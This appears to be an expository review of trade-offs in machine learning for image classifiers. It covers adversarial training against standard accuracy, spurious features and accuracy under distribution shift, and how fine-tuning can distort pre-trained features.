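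A larger network had a standard accuracy of 95.3% after ordinary training. With TRADES, its standard accuracy was 6.7 points lower at β = 1 (88.6%) and 10.4 points lower at β = 6 (84.9%), while its robust accuracy was 49.1% and 56.6% respectively. Plain adversarial training gave the same type of network 87.3% standard and 47.0% robust accuracy, both slightly lower than with TRADES at β = 1.

If all mistakes count equally and attacks always defeat the ordinary network, that network is the best of the three when attackers perturb fewer than about 12% of inputs. TRADES at β = 1 is best between 12% and 33%, and β = 6 is best above that. Developers have to choose β before training, when they may have little idea how often attackers will target the model, and changing it requires retraining.

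### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. With the same budget, the larger network at β = 6 scored 81.2% against one well-known method and 56.4% against 1,000 steps of PGD. Zhang and colleagues also list five earlier CIFAR-10 defences with robust accuracies between 0% and 15% under attacks that exposed their weakness. These defences masked the gradient, which misleads attacks that follow it but doesn't remove the input changes that fool the model.

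AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench runs on each model, reduces this problem. One of them, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so masking the gradient doesn't stop it. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes AutoAttack as the standard benchmark for robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues note that 40 steps of PGD tend to give a robust accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack, so the TRADES figures above are probably a little too high.

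### The gap across 186 models

RobustBench lists the standard accuracy of each robust model but not what an ordinary model would have scored. Bunzel's VanillaBench, published in July 2026, adds this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models in four of the leaderboard's tracks, each a combination of dataset, budget and measure of size.

One comparison is with the best ordinary model for the dataset, whatever its design. This comparison is the relevant one for a buyer who could choose any model, but it mixes the effect of adversarial training with the effect of differences in architecture. To separate them, Bunzel also looked up the accuracy of the same network after ordinary training. Bunzel found a published figure for the same architecture in 90 cases and used a related network in another 94, such as WideResNet-40-8 in place of the larger WideResNet-70-16. Two models had no match.

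| Track | Robust models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to best ordinary model | Mean gap to same or related network | Mean gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, overall length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
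| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The loss is by far the largest on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. However, the 17.5-point figure is doubtful. Bunzel lists the most robust CIFAR-100 model with a standard accuracy of 75.13% and a gap of 20.21 points, which implies that the related ordinary network scored 95.34%. That is the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, so somebody probably copied the wrong number, and other approximate matches may contain the same mistake. The 14.0-point figure from exact matches is more reliable, although it comes from only ten models.

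The comparison isn't entirely fair even when the architectures match. About a quarter of the models in the main CIFAR-10 track used extra training data, which would have helped an ordinary network too. On ImageNet, many of the ordinary figures come from an older training recipe, even though better ones exist for the same networks. These differences can make the loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training look smaller than it is. They also weaken the evidence from the two robust models that each scored about 0.4 points higher than their ordinary counterparts.

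The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinarily trained model. Its architecture, WideResNet-94-16, has no published accuracy under ordinary training. The loss would be only 1.7 points compared with an ordinarily trained WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34%, but that network is much smaller and was trained without the hundreds of millions of extra images used for the robust model.

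VanillaBench's robust models all date from 2024 or earlier. Some of its figure captions contradict its tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest standard accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, which is impossible if the average is 87.5%. The tables are the better source, and their figures for the most robust models agree with the original paper.

### More data, larger models and better recipes

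The gap between robust models' ordinary accuracy and the best ordinary accuracy has narrowed, most clearly on ImageNet. The robust models there averaged 62.6% in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024, while the best ordinary accuracy rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%.

Some of the early loss in accuracy came from poor training recipes. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) changed the recipe for one ImageNet network and raised its standard accuracy from 62.3% to 69.1% and its robust accuracy from 28.8% to 34.6%.

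Synthetic images have been another large source of progress. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but image generators can produce as many more as developers have the computing power to train on. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted formulas that predict the loss from network size and the number and quality of the images. They used the formulas to plan a larger run with 300 million images, which reached a robust accuracy of about 74%, 3 points above the previous record, and a standard accuracy of 93.7%.

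Their formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model needed. In a small test with attacked images, people's accuracy also levelled off at about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original labels. A change of 8/255 can therefore make the original label wrong, contrary to the usual definition of robust accuracy, so part of the remaining robust error comes from the test itself.

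### Combining a robust and an ordinary classifier

Developers can also combine the answers of a robust model and an ordinary one. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this by using a difference in confidence. Robust classifiers tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack, while ordinary classifiers under attack are often wrong with great confidence.

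MixedNUTS therefore ignores the ordinary model's confidence and uses only its choice of class, which counts as 1 while every other class counts as 0. It then takes a weighted average with the robust model's probabilities:

mixed output = (1 − w) × ordinary choice + w × robust probabilities

The mixed model gives the robust model's answer only if the robust model's probability for it exceeds its probability for the ordinary model's choice by more than (1 − w)/w. At w = 0.8, the required lead is 0.25. Suppose that on a clean picture of a cat the robust model gives "dog" a probability of 0.45 and "cat" 0.40, while the ordinary model chooses "cat". The lead is 0.05, so the mixed model answers "cat". Under attack, the ordinary model might choose "truck" while the robust model gives "cat" 0.70 and "truck" 0.05. The lead is now 0.65, so the mixed model gives the robust model's answer, "cat".

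Before mixing, a formula with three adjustable numbers makes the robust model's hesitant answers more hesitant still. Neither model needs retraining. Bai and colleagues report these standard and robust accuracies:

| Dataset | Robust model alone | MixedNUTS | Ordinary model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% / 71.1% | 95.2% / 69.7% | 98.5% / 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.2% / 42.7% | 83.1% / 41.8% | 91.4% / 0% |
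| ImageNet | 78.9% / 59.6% | 81.5% / 58.5% | 86.2% / 0% |

Mixing recovers 35% to 49% of the lost standard accuracy and lowers robust accuracy by about 1 point. On CIFAR-10, if all mistakes count equally, MixedNUTS is the best of the three when attackers perturb between about 5% and 59% of inputs. Developers can adjust MixedNUTS's balance between standard and robust accuracy after training, which they can't do with a TRADES model. In a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, mixing an ordinary network with a β = 6 network also gave a better balance than training with an intermediate β. The mixture was larger, but a single TRADES network of the same total size did no better than the original one.

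Running both models takes 25% more computation than the robust model alone on CIFAR-10 and about twice as much on ImageNet. Testing the mixture also takes care, because reducing the ordinary model's output to only its chosen class removes the gradient that most attacks use. Bai and colleagues therefore used a smooth substitute in their attacks. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 43.0% under an attack that relied less on the substitute and 41.8% under the full version.

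### Changing a model after adversarial training

The record CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench is one that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, later modified with the method in *MeanSparse* (2024). In that paper, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues observed that adversarial training weakens fragile features but doesn't remove them. Their method filters the signals inside the network without changing its weights. It computes the mean and standard deviation of each internal channel over the training images. When the network is in use, the filter replaces any value close to its channel's mean with that mean and leaves larger deviations unchanged. This removes small deviations, which are common and carry little information about the class, but which an attacker can add up in large numbers.

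This raised the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered its standard accuracy only from 93.68% to 93.63%. On ImageNet, the best model's robust accuracy rose from 59.56% to 62.12%, again with almost no loss of standard accuracy. The method doesn't replace adversarial training, because an ordinary network with the same filter still had a robust accuracy of practically zero at 8/255.

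The filter masks the gradient, so some of the improvement may not be real. Amini and colleagues checked this on a ResNet-18 with an attack designed to avoid changes the filter would block. The network's robust accuracy was 51.6% without the filter. With the filter, it was 53.6% under this attack and 53.9% under ordinary PGD. Most of the gain on this small network was therefore real, but the record model is far larger and may behave differently.

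Research from 2025 and 2026 still treats the loss of accuracy as unsolved. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) calls the trade-off hard to handle, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) aims to raise standard and robust accuracy together instead of balancing them. Gains on small networks can be slight. The new method in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* reaches 82.6% standard and 51.0% robust accuracy, compared with ReBAT's 82.1% and 50.7%.

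Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, modifies the last layer of existing robust models. This layer usually multiplies the network's internal features by learned weights, which makes it sensitive to subtle differences between classes but also to attacks. Choosing the class whose typical features are closest to the input's is more stable but worse at telling classes apart. Wang combines the two methods by using the original layer's predictions to adjust the typical features, and reports better robustness after briefly fine-tuning only the last layer. Small changes to the input can abruptly change the combined layer's output, which again makes ordinary gradient attacks fail, so Wang had to design a stronger test that attacks several substitute models.

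## When accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data, and when it does not

An attacker chooses changes that harm a particular model, but a distribution shift does not depend on the model. Accuracy on ordinary test data could therefore predict performance better after a shift than under attack, and experiments on thousands of models show that it often does. The main exceptions involve models that rely on a feature that matches the label in the training data but not in the data they are later used on.

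### How a misleading feature wins the test

Researchers call such a feature spurious. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many pictures of a collapsed lung also show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube scores well on this dataset but can miss patients who have not been treated yet. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives an example from CelebA, a collection of face photographs. It contains very few blond men, so models meant to detect blond hair typically learn to use gender instead.

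Suppose that the tube points to the right diagnosis in 95% of the training images and the appearance of the lung does so in 85%. The lung's appearance is the causal feature, because its connection with the disease is the same everywhere. At another hospital, doctors insert tubes for many other reasons, and the tube is right only 50% of the time. If a model follows the tube in a share w of the cases where the two features disagree, and the lung in the rest, then

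accuracy = w × (accuracy of the tube) + (1 − w) × (accuracy of the lung)

| Share w | Accuracy at the first hospital | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lung only) | 85% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 67.5% |
| 1 (tube only) | 95% | 50% |

Each point of accuracy gained at the first hospital lowers accuracy at the new one by 3.5 points. Training pushes w towards 1 because, when the tube and the lung point to different answers, the tube predicts the correct one more often. Testing on more images from the first hospital supports the same choice. But the lung-only model is more accurate overall once more than 22% of the images come from the new hospital.

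The ranking of models reverses only if the spurious feature is more accurate than the causal one before the shift and less accurate after it. If the tube still predicted the label correctly 90% of the time at the new hospital, it would still be more accurate than the lung, and the models that rely on it most would be the most accurate at both hospitals.

Models also differ in how well they read the causal feature. If several models all have w = 0.5 but read the lung correctly between 75% and 95% of the time, their accuracy ranges from 85% to 95% at the first hospital and from 62.5% to 72.5% at the new one. The two accuracies now rise together, although every model loses 22.5 points. A study can therefore find a positive correlation if its models differ mainly in how well they read the lung, or a negative one if they differ mainly in how much they rely on the tube.

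*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that even simple linear classifiers trained on easy tasks can rely on a spurious feature when the causal one is sufficient. It traces this failure to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that the spurious correlation creates in the training data.

### Accuracy on the line

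*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides the largest body of evidence for a positive correlation, with tests of more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. For each task, Miller and colleagues trained the models on data from one source, then measured their accuracy on new data from that source and on data from another. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points fell almost exactly on a line for many shifts. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

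| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs collected in the same way (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes from another collection (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in the same way (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
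| Wildlife cameras | New locations, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | New locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Using more training data, training for longer or changing a network's size moved a model along the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data. For these shifts, a developer who picks the model with the best ordinary test score will usually also get the most accurate model on the shifted data. The relationship is weaker for the wildlife-camera data, where the line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained for models trained from scratch.

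The relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is closest to a straight line on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the point at which the cumulative normal distribution reaches a. This stretches the differences close to 100%. Even a perfectly predictable loss of accuracy can be large. For example, a line through the origin with a slope of 0.7 on this scale links in-distribution accuracies of 95% and 99% to out-of-distribution accuracies of 87.5% and 94.8%.

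Miller and colleagues explain such lines with a simple model of the data. Each of two classes has normally distributed features, and the shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the noise by γ, then moves the class means some way in a random direction. For linear classifiers, the result is close to

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before the shift)

A random shift in the data has little effect when there are many features, because a random direction is then almost at right angles to the direction a given classifier uses. The effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for d features. This argument fails if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction, and the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can then disappear. Adversarial attacks choose the direction in this way, which explains how models with the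 same standard accuracy can have very different robust accuracies.

The theory also predicts that the linear relationship will weaken if a shift changes the pattern of variation among the features. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images. Noise that was independent from pixel to pixel gave an R² of 0.44, while noise with the same covariance as the images gave 0.93.

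### Effective robustness

A model's out-of-distribution accuracy reflects both its general skill and any special resistance to the shift. Effective robustness, a measure that Miller and colleagues credit to earlier work by Taori and colleagues, isolates the second part:

effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − the accuracy that the line predicts from the model's in-distribution accuracy

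The line comes from ordinary models trained only on in-distribution data. In the X-ray example, the models with w = 0.5 form a line on which accuracy is 22.5 points lower at the new hospital than at the first. The lung-only model scores 85% at both hospitals, but the line predicts 62.5% at the new one, so the model's effective robustness is 22.5 points. The tube-only model scores 50% at the new hospital, where the line predicts 72.5%, so its effective robustness is −22.5 points.

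High effective robustness doesn't make a model the best choice. A model with 70% accuracy at both hospitals would also be 22.5 points above the line, but the lung-only model is more accurate at both. The measure is useful for finding training methods that change the relation between the two accuracies instead of just improving both.

In the experiments of Miller and colleagues, few methods made models more accurate on shifted data than their accuracy on familiar data would predict. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images improved, but stayed on the line relating the two accuracies for ordinary models. On wildlife photographs, fine-tuned networks followed a different line. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning lay above the ordinary line, but fine-tuning tends to erode this advantage.

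### When equal test scores hide different models

Effective robustness has no clear meaning if ordinary models' accuracies on familiar and shifted data don't fall along a line. They don't on Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides from different hospitals that Koh and colleagues used. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy (no better than guessing) to 95% on the new one. Miller and colleagues still found large differences after averaging each model's results over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

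*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently in use. Sometimes the models differ only in the random seed, the number that determines their initial weights and the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues found these differences in behaviour in image recognition, language processing and medical prediction by using stress tests, which check a model on particular changes to its inputs.

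The X-ray example becomes underspecified if the tube predicts the label correctly in 85% of the training images, exactly as often as the lung does. Every value of w then gives 85% accuracy at the first hospital, so no test there can distinguish the models, but their accuracy at the new hospital ranges from 50% to 85%. Choosing the lung-only model loses no accuracy at the first hospital, so underspecification is not a trade-off, although it can do as much damage as one. The developer only needs some way to identify that model, such as a few labelled images from the new hospital.

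### Negative correlations in real data

With the tube at 95%, the wrong model scores higher on the ordinary test. Teney, Lin and colleagues call this misspecification in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), and they looked for it in Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each. They did this for between one and ten passes through the data, with ten seeds each, to get 1,000 ordinary models. They also trained 24,000 models with a penalty that discourages them from responding to the same internal features, so that the models would vary more.

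For nearly all of the ten networks, the ordinary models that scored higher on the familiar hospitals tended to score lower on the new one. The differences in familiar accuracy were small, and some of the patterns are visible only in enlarged plots. The varied models covered a much wider range and made the pattern clearer. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals and on the new one rose together up to a point, after which further gains on the familiar hospitals came with losses on the new one.

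Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the negative correlation between accuracy on familiar and shifted data because of how they selected models. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the correlation disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar accuracy on familiar data. Many studies also keep only the version of each model that scores best on familiar data, which discards the versions that would do best after the shift.

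This criticism is convincing for Camelyon17, but it doesn't overturn the results of Miller and colleagues. Their models differed widely in architecture and training data, and so mainly in how well they interpret images. Retraining one layer of a fixed network leaves that ability largely unchanged and mostly affects which features the network relies on. As in the X-ray example, differences in ability produce a positive correlation between accuracy on familiar and shifted data, while differences in the features used can produce a negative one. Developers face the first kind of difference when they choose an architecture and the second when they decide how long to train it.

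The negative correlation also appeared in four of five other datasets, this time without the penalty. This is unsurprising in Waterbirds, where models tell land birds from waterbirds, because the dataset's creators deliberately placed most of the training birds against a matching background. The out-of-distribution score is a model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst. A more natural example uses abstracts of research papers, which models sort into 172 subject categories. The training and test abstracts come from different periods, and the model versions that were most accurate on one period were not the most accurate on the other.

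Noise in the data can also be enough to make the correlation between accuracy on familiar and shifted data negative when combined with nuisance features, which have no real bearing on the label, according to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024). They prove a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error of linear classifiers under these conditions. They also say that a strong spurious feature can overshadow more complex causal ones, which enlarges the space of nuisance features.

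### Which shifts break the correlation

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, identifies one sufficient condition, which is that the spurious correlation either reverses after the shift or becomes weak enough relative to the noise. The fall from 95% to 50% in the X-ray example is an instance of this weakening.

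Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined still showed accuracy on the line. They conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for testing whether a method avoids spurious features. Removing spurious features gives no advantage if they remain useful in the test data. This would help to explain why *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully done ordinary training performed as well as the best methods designed for unfamiliar data across seven datasets.

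But a dataset that tests poorly for spurious features can still predict how well a model will perform in deployment. If satellite images from later years preserve most of the correlations in earlier ones, the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data is the right choice for processing them. The more serious concern is that average accuracy over all the shifted data can hide groups for which that model is the wrong choice.

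Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, gives each shifted example a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to find a subset of a given size on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy on familiar data. They then measured this correlation on models that were not used to select the subset.

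| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
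| PACS (objects in sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The most striking case is the chest X-rays, where the correlation is 0.86 across all the shifted images but −0.60 for a subset containing 77% of them. The strong overall correlation therefore depends on the remaining 23%. Models with better overall scores did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

A deliberate search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the controls matter. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the selected images are not simply the hardest ones. Choosing the subset with one family of architectures and testing it on another weakened the negative correlation but did not reverse it. Mislabelled images could produce the same pattern, because a better model's predictions match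 wrong labels less often. That might explain a small subset such as the one in PACS, but it is unlikely to explain three quarters of the X-rays.

Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, showed positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00, when they classified the selected subsets without additional training on the datasets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues caution against calling this robustness, because both sets of images may have been unfamiliar to the models, or both may have been in their training data. In either case, the comparison would not measure a shift from familiar to unfamiliar data.

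Developers would ideally detect a harmful shift before collecting new labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. This requires no labels, and the agreement rate often follows a line similar to the one for accuracy. The approach can fail when models rely on spurious features, because two models that both rely on the chest tube will agree even when both are wrong. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared several methods of predicting accuracy without labels and found that they fail when strong spurious correlations define the groups in the data. In a follow-up test on PACS, where the groups were ordinary object categories, five methods worked again, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between predicted and actual performance.

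### How robustness to attack and robustness to shift interact

Adversarial training reduces a model's reliance on fragile features, but spurious features aren't always fragile. Changing each pixel value by 8/255 can't remove a chest tube from an X-ray or turn a meadow into a desert. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training makes a classifier rely on the one strong feature instead of the many weak ones. If the strong feature were a background that became uninformative after a shift, this classifier's accuracy would fall from 95% to 50%, while the accuracy of a classifier that averages the weak features would not change.

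Moayeri and colleagues (2022) found that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features. This happened with attacks that limit the overall length of the change, and with attacks that limit the change to each feature if the spurious feature had the larger scale. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) examined when the conflict occurs. Their artificial data have two noisy features, a core one that always belongs to the correct class and a spurious one that usually does. They trained a linear classifier, perturbed the training data to make it fail, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then compared the two classifiers on data in which the spurious feature was no longer informative.

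The outcome depended on the type of attack, the strength of the spurious correlation and how easily a classifier could separate the classes using each feature:

- With a limit on overall length, the perturbations gave no consistent improvement and often increased reliance on the spurious feature.
- With a limit per feature and a moderate spurious correlation, they reduced this reliance in a wide range of cases.
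- With a limit per feature and a very strong spurious correlation, they reduced it if the core feature was easier to separate and increased it if the spurious one was.

One likely reason is that a per-feature attack removes the same amount from every feature, which shrinks weaker features by a larger proportion. Suppose the core feature averages 2 in one class and −2 in the other, while the spurious feature averages 1 and −1. An attack of 0.2 shrinks the core feature's average by 10% and the spurious feature's by 20% wherever the spurious feature points to the right class. The second classifier is therefore likely to rely more on the core feature. Swapping the two sizes reverses the effect. An attack with a limit on overall length instead changes each feature in proportion to the weight the classifier gives it. The classifier gives the spurious feature less weight for its size because that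 feature is sometimes wrong, so the attack shrinks the core feature by a larger proportion.

Standard adversarial training, which renews the perturbations at every step, produced similar patterns. But all of these experiments used linear classifiers on artificial data with two features, and the theoretical plots use a perturbation budget of only 0.01 for features that average between 0.5 and 3. Wang, Pan and Wang acknowledge that it is hard to measure how separable the features are in real data. Developers therefore can't use these conditions to predict whether adversarial training will help a particular image classifier, so they have to test robustness to attack and robustness to shift separately.

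### Whether causal features resolve the conflict

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* that accuracy and robustness conflict because they place incompatible demands on a model. To be as accurate as possible on the training data, a model should use every correlation that helps prediction, but to be robust it must keep working when some of those correlations change. A model that uses only causal features can meet both demands if developers judge it by its accuracy under such changes, which Binkyte and colleagues call interventional accuracy.

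In the X-ray example, this means judging the models by their results at the new hospital as well. The lung-only model is then the better choice, but its accuracy at the first hospital is still 10 percentage points below that of the tube-only model. Causal reasoning helps identify which accuracy is worth having, but it doesn't restore the accuracy that the spurious feature provided. If the model will only ever be used at the first hospital and practices there never change, ignoring the tube sacrifices useful accuracy.

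Binkyte and colleagues simulated data on patients who return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The data include measurements that reflect a patient's health and artefacts of how a particular hospital records data. A model built with full knowledge of the causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, did best on fairness, privacy and explainability, but a model that combined partial causal knowledge with training on several hospitals did better on an unseen hospital. This is encouraging because developers rarely know the full graph, but it is only one simulation, which they chose as a clear illustration of their argument.

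Without a reliable causal graph, developers have to infer the causal features from differences between environments. This fails if all the environments share the same spurious correlation. For example, if every hospital in the training data inserts chest tubes after diagnosis, the presence of a tube may predict the diagnosis as consistently across hospitals as the appearance of the lung does. A wrong graph can also lead developers to remove a useful feature and keep a harmful one.

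*From Training to Deployment* (2026) proposes a way to check an existing model without retraining it. The method measures how sensitive the model is to each feature in several environments, and flags the features whose influence varies. In the linear setting the paper analyses, the method is guaranteed to identify exactly the spurious features if they shift between environments and the causal features do not. If the causal features shift too, for example because one hospital treats sicker patients, this guarantee no longer holds.

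Removing every spurious feature may not give the best predictions after a shift. In simulations in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026), keeping an input, X, gave better predictions than dropping it when another variable shifted, but worse predictions when X itself shifted by a large amount. Both shifts changed the distribution of the available inputs in exactly the same way, so a method that used this distribution to choose inputs could not distinguish between them. Its error was between those from always keeping X and always dropping it.

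## How a better pre-trained model can become a worse fine-tuned or compressed one

Fine-tuning usually makes a model more accurate on data like the fine-tuning examples but can make it less accurate on other data. The size of this loss depends on both the fine-tuning method and the pre-training. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, the pre-trained model with the better score became the worse one after fine-tuning or quantisation.

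### How fine-tuning distorts useful features

The last layer of a pre-trained image network, called the head, turns the network's internal features into a score for each class. New classes need a new head, and developers can either train only the head or start from a random head and fine-tune all the weights. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared these methods on ten distribution shifts, such as from sketches to photographs and from North American satellite images to African and European ones. They also tried training the head first and then all the weights.

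| Training | Average in-distribution accuracy | Average out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On familiar data, ordinary fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate than training only the head, but on shifted data it was about 7 points less accurate. Three of the ten shifts account for most of that 7-point gap. Ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate on two others, where the shifted photographs closely resembled the training data.

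Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a two-input example in which the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pre-training has produced one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the head multiplies this feature by v. In every fine-tuning example, x₂ is zero.

- Training only the head gives v = 2, which makes the output correct for every input.
- Fine-tuning all the weights from v = 0 only has to make v × b₁ equal 2. It raises both numbers together and stops at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. (With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays at its initial value of −1, which determines where they stop.) Because x₂ is always zero, b₂ never changes. The final output is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the fine-tuning data perfectly but underestimates the effect of x₂ by more than a third.

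Fine-tuning has changed the feature for the kind of input it used and left it unchanged for other inputs, so a single head can no longer suit both. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because v rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2. They prove a similar result for larger linear networks, provided that the pre-trained features are good and the shifted data vary in directions that the fine-tuning data lack. In their experiments, they used the shifted data to pick the learning rate (the size of each weight update) and the stopping point for both methods. Ordinary fine-tuning then reached 61.3% accuracy on that data, while training only the head reached 67.1%.

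Training the head first avoids the distortion in the example, since fine-tuning then starts at v = 2 with no error to correct. On one of the real datasets, it reduced the movement of the features about twentyfold. It also gave the best average accuracy on both kinds of data, so the conflict between the other two methods was not a strict trade-off. On familiar satellite images, however, it reached 51.8% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, possibly because the pre-trained features were poor for such images.

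The direct evidence for distortion is weaker than the accuracy results. As the explanation predicts, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images further than those of shifted images, but only by about 13%.

### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a remedy that works after fine-tuning. They mainly studied CLIP, a vision-language model that can classify a picture without fine-tuning by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". The original and the fine-tuned model have the same structure, so one can average them weight by weight:

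averaged weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights

The method is called WiSE-FT. With α = 0.5, it beat both models on both kinds of data:

| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted versions of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two | 86.8% | 76.9% |

WiSE-FT can average the weights of the original and fine-tuned models because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and stays in the same region, where every point on the straight line between the two models has high accuracy. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights typically gives one that is no better than guessing. The original and fine-tuned models also make different mistakes. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the head, which makes averaging the weights equivalent to averaging the outputs,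 the original model was more confident on most of the shifted data and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ordinary ImageNet. Each model therefore tended to determine the answer where it was more accurate. MixedNUTS also relies on differences in confidence, but it has to run two networks, while WiSE-FT produces one.

Wortsman and colleagues also found that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide for choosing fine-tuning settings, which is another case of underspecification. Models fine-tuned with two different learning rates differed by only 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy but by as much as 8 points in accuracy on shifted data.

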